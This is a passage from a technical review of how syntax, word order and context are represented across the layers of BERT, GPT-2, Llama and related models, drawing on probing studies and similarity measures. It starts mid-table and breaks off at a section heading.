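| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
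| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

Layer 7 is the seventh or eighth of BERT-base's twelve layers, depending on whether the count starts at 1 or 0. Layers 15 and 16 are roughly two-thirds of the way up BERT-large. Layer 15 gives more correct links, while layer 16 gives more correct roots.

BERT-base beats the strongest baseline, an untrained LSTM layer, by 20 points. That layer mixes in context from other words but has learned nothing about language, and its trees are mostly simple variations on a chain linking each word to the next. The 20-point gap doesn't isolate what BERT learned in training, because the baseline is an LSTM rather than a copy of BERT with random weights.

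The probe also needs only a small part of each hidden state. B reduces BERT-base's 768 numbers to one number per row, and accuracy stops improving once B has 64 to 128 rows.

### Where the score peaks in different models

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five models with different designs. In three of them, they also took vectors from inside each layer, between attention and the small network that follows it.

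| Model | What a token can attend to | Number of layers | Best trees (counting layers from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Both sides | 12 | Midway through layer 8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Both sides | 12 | After layer 9 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both sides | 22 | Midway through layer 15 |
| GPT-2 | Left side only | 12 | Midway through layer 8 |
| GPT-J-6B | Left side only | 28 | After layer 8 |

The first four models peak between 60% and 75% of the way up their layers. BERT and GPT-2 peak at the same point, although BERT is a masked model and GPT-2 is generative. GPT-J is also generative but peaks less than a third of the way up. It differs from GPT-2 in size, depth and how its layers work, so we can't tell from this comparison why it peaks earlier.

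The exact positions are uncertain because Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. When they rescaled GPT-2's vectors to a standard size, the peak moved by half a layer and the best score fell from 77.6% to 77.4%.

Agarwal and colleagues trained structural probes on every layer of their 32 models, which have up to 8 billion parameters. In most of the models, the layer where the probes recovered trees best was in the first half. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's input embedding from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. This may have changed which layers did best, so it is hard to know how much of the difference from BERT comes from the models and how much from the subtraction.

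### Phrases and whole sentences

Some links in a sentence tree attach phrases to the main verb, and others connect words within a phrase. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", "film", "reviews" and "from" attach to "received", while the links The–film, positive–reviews and from–critics are within phrases. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compared the depths at which the two kinds of link become readable in BERT.

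They took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. For each layer ℓ, they trained a structural probe on a weighted mixture of the vectors from layers 0 to ℓ. They built the full tree and calculated separate attachment scores for the whole-sentence links and the links inside each phrase. They then used Tenney and colleagues' formula to convert each series of scores into an expected layer.

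In BERT-base and BERT-large, the whole-sentence links had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns tested. Someya and colleagues concluded that BERT forms small structures in its lower layers and joins them into the structure of the whole sentence in its higher layers.

Distance may explain part of this. In the sentence about the film, the whole-sentence links span one, two and three words, while those inside phrases all join neighbours. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words. They take this as support for the bottom-up account, but deeper layers' advantage with distant words could also produce the same result even if it made no difference whether a link was inside a phrase or not. Comparing the two kinds of link at equal distances would help separate these explanations. An expected layer can also rise just because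 the gains are more evenly spread, as Niu and colleagues pointed out.

GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern. In its small and medium versions, the expected layers for phrases and whole sentences were close together, which suggests that they develop in parallel. Someya and colleagues caution that their method follows changes from layer to layer, but a generative model also builds a sentence from left to right.

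They then asked whether timing matters for grammar. They gave BERT pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". To score a sentence, they masked its tokens one at a time and combined the probabilities BERT gave the original tokens. BERT-base preferred the correct sentence in 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

Compared with successes, the whole-sentence structure tended to appear earlier in BERT-base's failures and later in BERT-large's. In one BERT-large success, the vectors for "customers" and "prefer" came together around layer 5 of 24, while in one failure the subject and verb came together only around layer 12. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best range of layers for connecting the parts of a sentence, and that connecting them too early or too late leads to errors.

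The evidence for this is thin. There were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions. Nobody changed the timing to see whether the errors changed too. In the published examples, both failures also have two plural nouns before the verb, as in "The consultants behind the architects", while both successes have a plural subject followed by a singular noun, as in "The authors beside the chef". Four examples can't settle the matter, but the second noun's grammatical number could affect the probe's tree regardless of what BERT does with it.

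### Sentences that mislead the probes

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for such an effect in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They tested probes on natural sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones that varied one property at a time. The results show which sentences lower an attachment score. They can't show how syntax changes with depth, because the tests used only layer 16 of each model, out of 32 in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 24 in BERT-large.

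The distance between linked words had the largest effect on the probes' accuracy. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", each added adverb moves the subject further from its verb. At a distance of three words, accuracy on that link had fallen by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than raw distances between hidden states.

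In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other. The outer subjects and verbs are higher in the tree but further apart. The probes recovered the link between "fox" and "protects" more often than the outer links, so the distance between words affected recovery more than their depth in the tree.

An extra noun before the verb caused errors even in simple sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big". In these sentences, a version of the probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link often attached the verb to both nouns. Wrong trees outnumbered correct ones, although BERT-large was somewhat less affected. "The dog near us barked" has the same construction, which these probes handle badly.

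The probes made more errors when the second noun had the same number as the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. Word predictability made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the probes merely pick out familiar word combinations.

Hewitt had been more optimistic about the effect of extra nouns. His blog post shows trees from BERT-large for four sentences, with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stay close together in all four trees, though the trees contain other errors, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Four hand-picked sentences are much weaker evidence than a controlled set of 80,000, and Hewitt presented them only as a sign that the idea was worth testing.

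Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The models may encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can read accurately, or they may represent the sentence incorrectly.

Accuracy also depends on the type of link. Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 grammatical relations separately. Links within fixed expressions were among the easiest to recover, while links from a main verb to the verb of an adverbial clause were among the hardest. An example of the harder type is the link from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

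Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that can act as head. Relations with a greater variety of heads had lower scores. If BERT encoded a relation in the same abstract way for every word, this variety should matter less. A relation's frequency was a poor predictor of its score. The probe recovers passive auxiliaries very well and adverbial clauses less well, though the two are about equally common in the data.

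### Good trees and good grammar

One might expect a model with better trees to have better grammar too. To choose correctly between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates", a model needs to match the verb to "prints", not "vase". BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such minimal pairs, each made up of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence that differ as little as possible. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

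For each of their 32 models, Agarwal and colleagues compared the best layer's attachment score on the acceptable sentences with the share of pairs the model passed. Attachment scores explained about 5% of the variation in that share between models, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.117). Scores from another probe, trained to identify each word's head directly, explained none of it.

The structural probe's scores were significantly related to only one of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP: anaphor agreement, which covers the choice between words like "himself" and "herself". But a control probe, trained to recover the distances between words' static GloVe vectors, significantly predicted success on irregular word forms. That probe had learned nothing about trees, so a single correlation of this kind is poor evidence that tree structure explains a model's grammar.

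A comparison of 32 models could miss a real relationship, especially as most of them did well on BLiMP and their scores varied little. The researchers therefore also looked within each model. For four difficult sets of pairs, they checked the link that mattered most, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate", and counted how often the probe and the model were both right or both wrong. In three of the four sets, this match rate was between 40% and 60% for most models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

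They also compared each model's full trees for the pairs it passed with those for the pairs it failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they passed.

A high attachment score is therefore not good evidence of grammatical skill, at least in English. The models may still represent syntax in a form that tree distances don't capture, or they may choose the right verb from simpler clues, such as whether the subject is plural. Earlier studies cited by Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a second noun with the same number as the subject raises the probability that models give to the correct verb form. However, such a noun makes the correct tree harder for the probes to recover.

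Probes trained on grammaticality itself have had more success. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on artificial sentence pairs beat the models' own probabilities on the BLiMP benchmark, with the best results generally in the middle layers. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes generally did worse than probabilities, although they did better on some kinds of grammar in nearly all models. The probes in that comparison had a harder task, because they judged each sentence against a fixed threshold, while the probabilities were only used to rank the two sentences in a pair.

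### What it means for syntax to come early

Syntactic properties peak at different depths in BERT, so "early" fairly describes parts of speech but not whole trees. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's averages, usual parts of speech fall between layers 3 and 4 and a word's head at about layer 6. Jawahar and colleagues found the top phrases clearest at layer 7. Whole trees peak at about layer 8, above the peaks for subject and object number, two tasks that Jawahar and colleagues classed as semantic.

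In GPT-J and most of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, even whole trees are recovered best from layers in the lower half, so "early" is a better description for those models. But an attachment score averages over many kinds of link, most of them short, so the layer with the best overall score may be worse than a deeper layer at connecting distant words.

A peak also doesn't mark the point where syntax disappears. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 generative models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared three kinds of question:

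- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the annotated trees, "him" or "he" is one step from the verb "eat" or "ate" in all three questions. But at most layers of every model, the probes' distance between the pronoun and the verb was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third. The extra word "to" could explain the increase but not the decrease. Chen and Chin suggest phases, units that Chomsky proposed for the building of sentences, as one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, the hidden states contain distinctions that the annotated trees leave out.

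Chen and Chin also measured the distance between "what" and the pronoun, which is two steps in all three trees. The measured distance was larger in the third question than in the first at 94% of layers in the median model. The difference between the second question and the first was weaker and appeared at fewer layers. The two differences did not peak at the same layer in any of the 13 models, and Chen and Chin reported the share of layers that showed each effect instead of a single best layer.

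## Tests that isolate or alter word order

Researchers have also tested word order separately from syntax, in three ways. Some tests check whether a probe can read a word's position from its vector, for example that "bites" is the second word of "dog bites man". Others check whether the hidden states show that an order is wrong, as in "dog man bites". A third kind checks whether order changes how the model represents a word's role, so that "dog" has a different vector as the biter than as the bitten. In BERT, the results suggest that these three effects appear at different depths.

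### How order enters the network

BERT gets its information about order from the position vectors in its input, usually called position embeddings. GPT-2 also adds position embeddings.

Llama and many other recent generative models use rotary encoding instead, which adds nothing to the input. Whenever attention compares two tokens, it first rotates the vectors it compares, by an angle that grows with each token's position. Suppose each place adds 10 degrees. The vectors of the third and fifth words then turn by 30 and 50 degrees, a difference of 20. For the 13th and 15th words, the angles are 130 and 150 degrees, and the difference is again 20. If **q** and **k** are the vectors that attention compares for the tokens in places m and n, and R(m) is the rotation for place m, then

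R(m)**q** · R(n)**k** = **q** · R(n − m)**k**

The position codes therefore affect the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. (Real models split each vector into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed.)

Generative models also get information about word order from one-directional attention. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so reversing a sentence changes what each token can attend to, even in a model without positional encodings.

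BERT's input embeddings already contain each word's position, so if position is easy to read from its lowest layers, that may be mainly because of this design. In Llama, the input embedding of "dog" is the same wherever the word appears, and the model's hidden states can gain information about position only through attention.

### Reading a word's position

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of BERT-base to find the nth token of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9. (The first token is always BERT's own marker.) The classifier scores each token using only that token's vector, then picks the token with the highest score. They trained it on about 21,000 newspaper sentences.

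Classifiers on layers 1 to 3 of the twelve were almost always right. From layer 4 on, accuracy fell sharply as n increased. Lin and colleagues conclude that BERT-base discards much of its information about position between layers 3 and 4. The better scores for small n may partly reflect information about parts of speech, because only certain kinds of word tend to appear near the start of a sentence.

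Further experiments tested the same layers for information about sentence structure. One task was to find the main auxiliary, which is "will" in "the cat will sleep". In all 40,000 training sentences, the main auxiliary was also the first auxiliary, so a classifier could succeed by learning to find either one. The two differed in the test sentences, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the main one is "will".

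Classifiers on layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base identified the main auxiliary almost every time. Past layer 5, accuracy was over 85% in both BERT-base and BERT-large. So in BERT-base, the main auxiliary becomes easy to find at about the depth where exact position becomes hard to read. Lin and colleagues describe this as a switch from linear to hierarchical information.

But the training set also contained sentences like "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", which taught the classifier that "can" is a wrong answer inside a relative clause. It may have learned to reject auxiliaries that appear soon after the word "that", which doesn't require analyzing the whole sentence.

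A similar task, finding the subject noun, gave mixed results. In "the queen bee can sting", the subject noun is "bee" although "queen" comes first. The later layers of BERT-base handled such sentences almost perfectly, but BERT-large did worse than chance, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. Both models did poorly on "the queen's bee can sting". They may have read "'s" as short for "is", as in "she's sleeping", which would make "queen" a subject. If so, they were relying on nearby words instead of the structure of the whole sentence.

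The paper also measures how much attention a verb pays to its subject compared with a distracting noun:

confusion = −log₂(attention to the subject / attention to both nouns)

A score of 0 means all of this attention goes to the subject, and a score of 1 means an even split. The average over BERT-base's layers was 0.97 for sentences like "the cat near the dog does sleep" and 0.85 for "the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep". Confusion fell by about 0.06 per layer, which is consistent with structure mattering more in deeper layers. But averages this close to 1 mean attention only slightly favoured the subject.

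Information about exact position fades early in BERT-base, but rougher information about order can last much longer. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested the final layer of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure. A linear classifier given the final vectors of two words from a sentence identified which came first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear formula also accounted for 68% of the variation in the words' positions. A drop in accuracy on exact position therefore doesn't mean that all information about order is lost. These results are compatible with *Open Sesame*, which used a different model and the harder task of finding the seventh token.

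### Noticing that an order is wrong

Jawahar and colleagues' bigram-shift task tests whether a probe can detect that two adjacent words have been swapped, as in "The dog us near barked". Accuracy on BERT-base peaked at layer 9 of 12.

*Topic Aware Probing* (2024) found that BERT's lowest vectors were no better than random ones for this task, even though position is fully available in the input embeddings. Besides the position of "us", a probe needs some sign that "us" rarely comes before "near", and that depends on combining information from several words. RoBERTa's lowest vectors did somewhat better than static GloVe vectors, so performance at the lowest level differs even between similar models.

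Scores on the task fall in the final layers of both models. The paper attributes this to those layers specialising in the predictions the models were trained to make. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, however, the score falls only 0.6 points from layer 9, the best layer, to layer 12.

A swap of neighbours often creates a rare word pair, and a model could notice that without any knowledge of grammar. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, tried to separate these possibilities. They changed the word order of sentences from the Penn Treebank, ran the original and changed versions through BERT-base, and measured how far the vectors moved:

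distortion(ℓ) = |Z(ℓ) − Z′(ℓ)| / √(Td)

Z(ℓ) contains the standardized d-dimensional vectors of all T words at layer ℓ. Z′(ℓ) contains the vectors from the changed sentence, rearranged to match the original word order. A distortion of 0 means the vectors did not change, while two unrelated sets of random vectors would give a distortion near √2 (about 1.41).

In one experiment, researchers cut sentences into chunks of one to seven words and shuffled the chunks. Shuffling single words distorted the vectors from the lower layers onward. Shuffling large chunks barely changed the vectors in the lower layers but distorted those in deeper layers. Large chunks keep most words next to their original neighbours, so this suggests that the lower layers draw mainly on nearby words and the deeper layers on wider context.

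*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) also found that BERT's vectors changed more when text was shuffled in smaller blocks. The cosine between its vectors for the original and shuffled text was 0.890 with blocks of eight words and 0.724 with single words. GPT-2 and RoBERTa seemed less sensitive, but the comparison averaged the token vectors, which can hide differences in order.

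To test the role of grammar, Alleman and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words and counted the phrase boundaries between them. In "the dog chased a cat", "the" and "dog" belong to the same phrase, so swapping them crosses no boundary. There is one boundary between "chased" and "a", because "a cat" is a phrase of its own, and there are two between "dog" and "chased", where "the dog" ends and "chased a cat" begins. Every swap moved the words by one place, but swaps across more boundaries caused more distortion, and the effect grew in deeper layers.

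The difference between swaps within a phrase and swaps across phrases remained after the researchers accounted for how often the two words occur together. Moving a whole phrase also caused less distortion than moving a stretch of the same length that wasn't a phrase. In untrained models, distortion was the same at every layer and for every kind of change, so the architecture alone can't explain these patterns. The results for neighbouring words also held in four other models, including RoBERTa and XLNet.

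Distortion alone doesn't show that a model has detected an error, since the vectors for "the dog chased a cat" and "the cat chased a dog" also differ, though both sentences are grammatical. Comparing phrases with non-phrases is more informative because it shows that the size of the change depends on grammatical structure. Together, this comparison and the late peak in bigram shift place sensitivity to disrupted order mostly in the middle and upper layers, though very local disruptions already affect the lower ones.

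### When order changes a word's role

People can usually guess who did what without knowing the word order. The words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" are enough to tell that the chef did the chopping. A probe may therefore identify subjects and objects correctly just by learning which nouns usually do things and which usually have things done to them.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order*, tested BERT-base and GPT-2 on sentences where this shortcut fails, such as "The onion chopped the chef". For each layer, they trained a small neural network to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary annotated text. They also trained one on the models' static word vectors, without position embeddings.

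They used this last probe to sort the test nouns. If it judged a noun more likely to be a subject, and the noun was in fact a subject, they called the noun prototypical. If the noun was in fact an object, they called it non-prototypical. They then did the same test with locally scrambled sentences, in which no word moved more than two places, and trained new probes for these. The curves for BERT-base looked like this:

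| Sentences | Nouns | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | In their usual role | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Normal order | In an unusual role | Low accuracy, rising through the first half of the network | High accuracy |
| Locally scrambled | In their usual role | Well above chance | About the same |
| Locally scrambled | In an unusual role | Close to chance | Close to chance |

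Most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual role, so an average over all nouns is high at every layer and hides the rise in the second row. That rise starts low partly by definition, because the researchers defined non-prototypical nouns as those that the probe on the static vector got wrong. The experiment also shows that the probes mostly make the same errors in the lower layers and become reliable only after the middle of the network.

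The other words in a sentence could also reveal that a noun has an unusual role, whatever their order. To rule this out, Papadimitriou and colleagues automatically swapped the subject and object in sentences from the same kind of text, producing sentences like "A hand raises her girl". The original and swapped sentences contain exactly the same words. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions, so the difference in classification must come from word order.

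In the scrambled sentences, nouns moved by at most two places and so stayed near the beginning or end of the sentence, but the probes could no longer identify unusual roles. A noun's rough position is therefore not enough to identify such a role, and the exact arrangement of the nouns around the verb seems to matter.

GPT-2 gave similar results, but the task is somewhat different for it. In "The onion chopped the chef", the vector for "chef" can reflect the verb, but the vector for "onion" can't, because "onion" comes before the verb. A probe on GPT-2 may largely be detecting whether a verb has already appeared.

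In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model's vector for a whole sentence depends only weakly on who acts and who is acted on. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that means the same, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with a swapped version that reverses who saved whom, "The author saved the lawyer".

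Across the layers of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the vector for the original sentence was closer to the vector for the swapped sentence than to the one for the passive sentence. People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original. Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same roles, using a wider range of sentence structures. Most scored below 60%, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used the attention weights from a single attention head in BERT's layer 11 reached 79%.

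These results are compatible with those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, who tested whether a noun is a subject or an object, which is a grammatical fact about one word. Denning and colleagues tested who performs the action, using one vector for the sentence. The two differ in a passive sentence, where "the author" is the subject but not the rescuer. Word order clearly affects how the upper layers represent a noun's grammatical role, but there is much less evidence that it makes the hidden states clearly represent who did what.

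### Models trained on shuffled text

Training a model on scrambled sentences tests how much it needs word order to learn a language. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word stayed in its original position. They then trained it further on ordinary text for a range of tasks. On average, it scored only 3.3 points below a model trained on normal text.

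For comparison, they trained another model on words drawn at random from the whole collection, which removes any information about which words occur together. Some of their results, in per cent, are:

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sentences with similar wording are paraphrases | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Finding each word's head, linear probe | 66.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
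| Finding each word's head, MLP probe | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Bigram shift, final layer | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right verb form after a misleading noun | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

An MLP probe can find a word's head 80% of the time from a model that was never trained on real sentences, so much of that score must come from what the probe itself learned. Bigram shift and verb agreement separate the models much better. On bigram shift, the model trained on shuffled text hardly does better than the one trained on random words, which supports using the task to test for knowledge of normal word order.

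Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked models succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together. The paraphrase test is less convincing evidence for this than it looks, because the models could learn about word order during the extra training on ordinary text. When the researchers shuffled that text too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks.

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled model had learned something about normal order. A linear classifier using the model's final layer could tell, with 65% to 72% accuracy, which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With a model that had no position embeddings, its accuracy was between 50% and 53%.

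Word order could have survived the shuffling in several ways. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a word such as "madhouse" stayed together in the right order. Short sentences often keep some of their original word pairs by chance. A model can also learn to associate positions with words, because only long sentences have a fortieth word, and long sentences use somewhat different vocabulary from short ones. In small test models, traces of order remained even when the pieces were shuffled, but disappeared when the link between length and vocabulary was also removed.

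They also found tasks on which shuffling lowered scores more. One was deciding whom "he" refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems with two possible answers, the normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%.

The word order information that survives shuffling is mostly local or approximate. When Ravishankar and colleagues probed for links between words, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between neighbouring words. Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on the shuffled RoBERTa and recovered at most 9.3% of the links in sentence trees, with little variation between layers. Hewitt and Manning recovered 48.9% by simply linking each word to the next. Approximate information about a word's position is evidently not enough to work out which words are linked in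 the tree.

### Newer generative models

Most layer-by-layer tests used BERT and GPT-2, neither of which has rotary encoding. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) studied three Greek models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which does have it. Greek marks subjects and objects with endings, so the Greek equivalents of "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" are both grammatical and mean the same thing. The researchers put this contrast inside relative clauses and trained a probe on each layer to tell the two orders apart.

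The probes did better than chance from the early layers on, were most accurate in the middle layers, and fell to near chance in the last ones. A probe trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 (of layers 0 to 31) also worked on many of the others, which suggests that these layers encode order in a similar way.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers. It labelled 99.3% of the verb-first clauses and 98.0% of the subject-first clauses as subject-first. They take the first figure, together with a reversal in the signs of the probe's weights around layer 22, as evidence that the late layers convert sentences to the standard order. But the probe could also label nearly every clause as subject-first if the vectors had merely changed in scale between layers. The weights in the last layers are hard to interpret too, because probes there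 barely beat chance.

The decline itself is also less certain than the rise towards the middle. The probes received only four numbers per sentence, such as the mean and variance of the hidden states, and these may miss information about order that individual word vectors still contain.

Other recent studies test how generative models handle scrambled text, but do not locate the effect in particular layers. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to restore scrambled expressions. For expressions the models could explain well when unscrambled, they succeeded 18.4% of the time when no neighbouring parts had stayed together and 40.2% of the time when two neighbouring pairs had. Keeping some local order therefore helps models a great deal in restoring the rest.

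Word order matters less when the task is to find an answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written-out reasoning with its words shuffled and asked for the final answer. OLMo-3.1-32B-Base, a model trained only to predict text, was right 78.3% of the time, about as often as when only the lines were out of order. Replacing the words with random ones reduced scores on a mathematics competition to between 0% and 2.7%. The shuffled reasoning may well still contain the answer as a number, so this doesn't prove that the models ignore order in general.

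### The sense in which word order comes early

For BERT-base, the evidence supports "word order sits early" only for exact position, which is easiest to read from the input embeddings and layers 1 to 3. A probe detects a swap of two words best at layer 9, and word order becomes a reliable guide to identifying unusual subjects only after the middle of the network.

Even the claim about position is doubtful for models like Llama, whose input embeddings contain no positions. In the Greek models, the difference between two grammatical orders was clearest in the middle layers. That result covers only one construction in three closely related models, and nobody in these studies has repeated the search for the nth token on a model with rotary encoding.

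## How much context changes a word's vector at each depth

Researchers can measure how much context changes a word's vector by comparing its vectors in different sentences. If "dog" has nearly the same vector at some layer wherever it appears, context has had little effect there. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this direct comparison, which shows whether the model's vectors for a word's senses already lie apart, from probing, which shows whether a classifier can learn to separate them.

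### Self-similarity and its correction

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran the same sentences through ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2 and measured each word's self-similarity. This is the average cosine between the word's vectors in different sentences:

self-similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) / (n² − n), for i ≠ j

Here **h**ᵢ is the word's hidden state in the ith of n sentences, all at the same layer. A value of 1 means the vectors all point the same way, so context has not changed their direction.

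Suppose a layer gives "play" the vector (4, 3) in a sentence about baseball, (4, −3) in one about Broadway and (5, 0) in one about children. The cosine similarity between the first two vectors is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, and between each of them and the third it is 20 / 25 = 0.80. The self-similarity of "play" at that layer is the average of 0.28, 0.80 and 0.80, which is 0.63.

That number has to be compared with the similarity of unrelated words at the same layer. In most layers of these models, vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, which raises every cosine. A word can therefore have a self-similarity of 0.95 even when context changes its vector substantially. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99 at that layer, the word's own vectors are less similar to each other than those of random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine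 of random words at each layer. If that average were 0.50 in the example, the adjusted self-similarity of "play" would be 0.13.

Adjusted self-similarity falls towards the upper layers in all three models, so context changes a word's vector more with depth. It falls furthest in GPT-2, where it is close to zero at the last layer. Anisotropy, measured as the average cosine between the vectors of two random words, generally rises with depth. In GPT-2 it is about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbs to almost 1 at layer 12. In BERT, however, the vectors of random words are more similar at layer 11 than at layer 12, the last layer.

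The models differ in how similar the vectors of words in the same sentence are. In ELMo, these vectors become more alike in the upper layers, as if the sentence's topic were spreading to every word. In BERT, they mostly become less alike but remain more alike than those of random words. In GPT-2, they are hardly more alike than those of random words at most layers.

### How much one fixed vector can explain

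Ethayarajh also asked how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. The measure is the share of variance that lies along the one direction that captures the most:

share = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

The σ's are the singular values of the table of the word's vectors. In the example, the best single direction is the first axis. The squares of the three vectors' first numbers add up to 16 + 16 + 25 = 57, and the vectors' squared lengths add up to 75, so the share is 57 / 75 = 0.76. As with self-similarity, Ethayarajh subtracts the result for random words.

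The adjusted share averaged less than 5% at every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concludes that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones, and that the models don't simply assign each word one of a few senses.

The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, however. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the share explained by one static vector should be 100% there. Yet Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% for all layers of ELMo, even before the adjustment. The unadjusted figure for GPT-2, about 30% in layers 2 to 11, also seems too low. When vectors have equal lengths, the share can't be lower than the self-similarity, and even random words have an average cosine of 0.6 in much of that range. The software may have subtracted each word's average vector first. The figure would then describe only the variation around the average,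 and a low value wouldn't mean that the average represents the word badly.

### When a few numbers dominate the cosine

Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve every problem with cosines. If every vector in the example had 20 as a third number, the cosine of (4, 3, 20) and (4, −3, 20) would be 407 / 425 = 0.96, up from 0.28, even though the third number carries no information about the word's context.

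In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found something similar in real models. They calculated how much each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector contributed to the average cosine between random words. At two of XLNet's upper layers, a single number contributed more than 99%. These "rogue dimensions" also vary a lot from word to word, so they affect which pairs look most alike. When they removed one number from the vectors at BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only about 5% of the variation in the old ones.

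The numbers that dominate the cosine don't influence the models' predictions to the same degree. They correlate strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without these numbers and found the results extremely sensitive to their removal. They recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each number's average over many words and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no single number can dominate.

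The fall in self-similarity is therefore less certain for whole vectors than for raw cosines. Later studies that standardise the vectors, or compare a word's senses with each other, give better evidence about what context adds.

### Whether the added context is word sense

A word's vectors can change with context without separating its meanings. Ethayarajh found some of the lowest self-similarities among words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct senses but appear in a wide variety of sentences. To test whether vectors separate a word's meanings, researchers have to check whether two uses with the same meaning have closer vectors than two uses with different meanings.

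The Word-in-Context dataset, introduced in *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), was designed for such tests. It pairs dictionary example sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The answer is "no" for the bed of a river and a bed to sleep in, and "yes" for a "window" that gives police time to catch thieves and a two-hour "window" of clear weather. The test set has 1,400 pairs, and the word has the same meaning in half of them, so random guessing gets 50% accuracy.

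Static vectors can do no better than guessing, because they give the word the same vector in both sentences. People got 80% right without seeing a list of senses. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) notes that without such a list, it is unclear how finely to divide a word's meanings. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had removed many pairs with subtle differences in meaning, on which people scored only 57%.

To run the test, researchers compute the cosine between the word's two vectors and answer "same" if it exceeds a threshold. They don't need a trained probe, and they need labelled examples only to choose the threshold.

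### Llama 2 and the missing right-hand context

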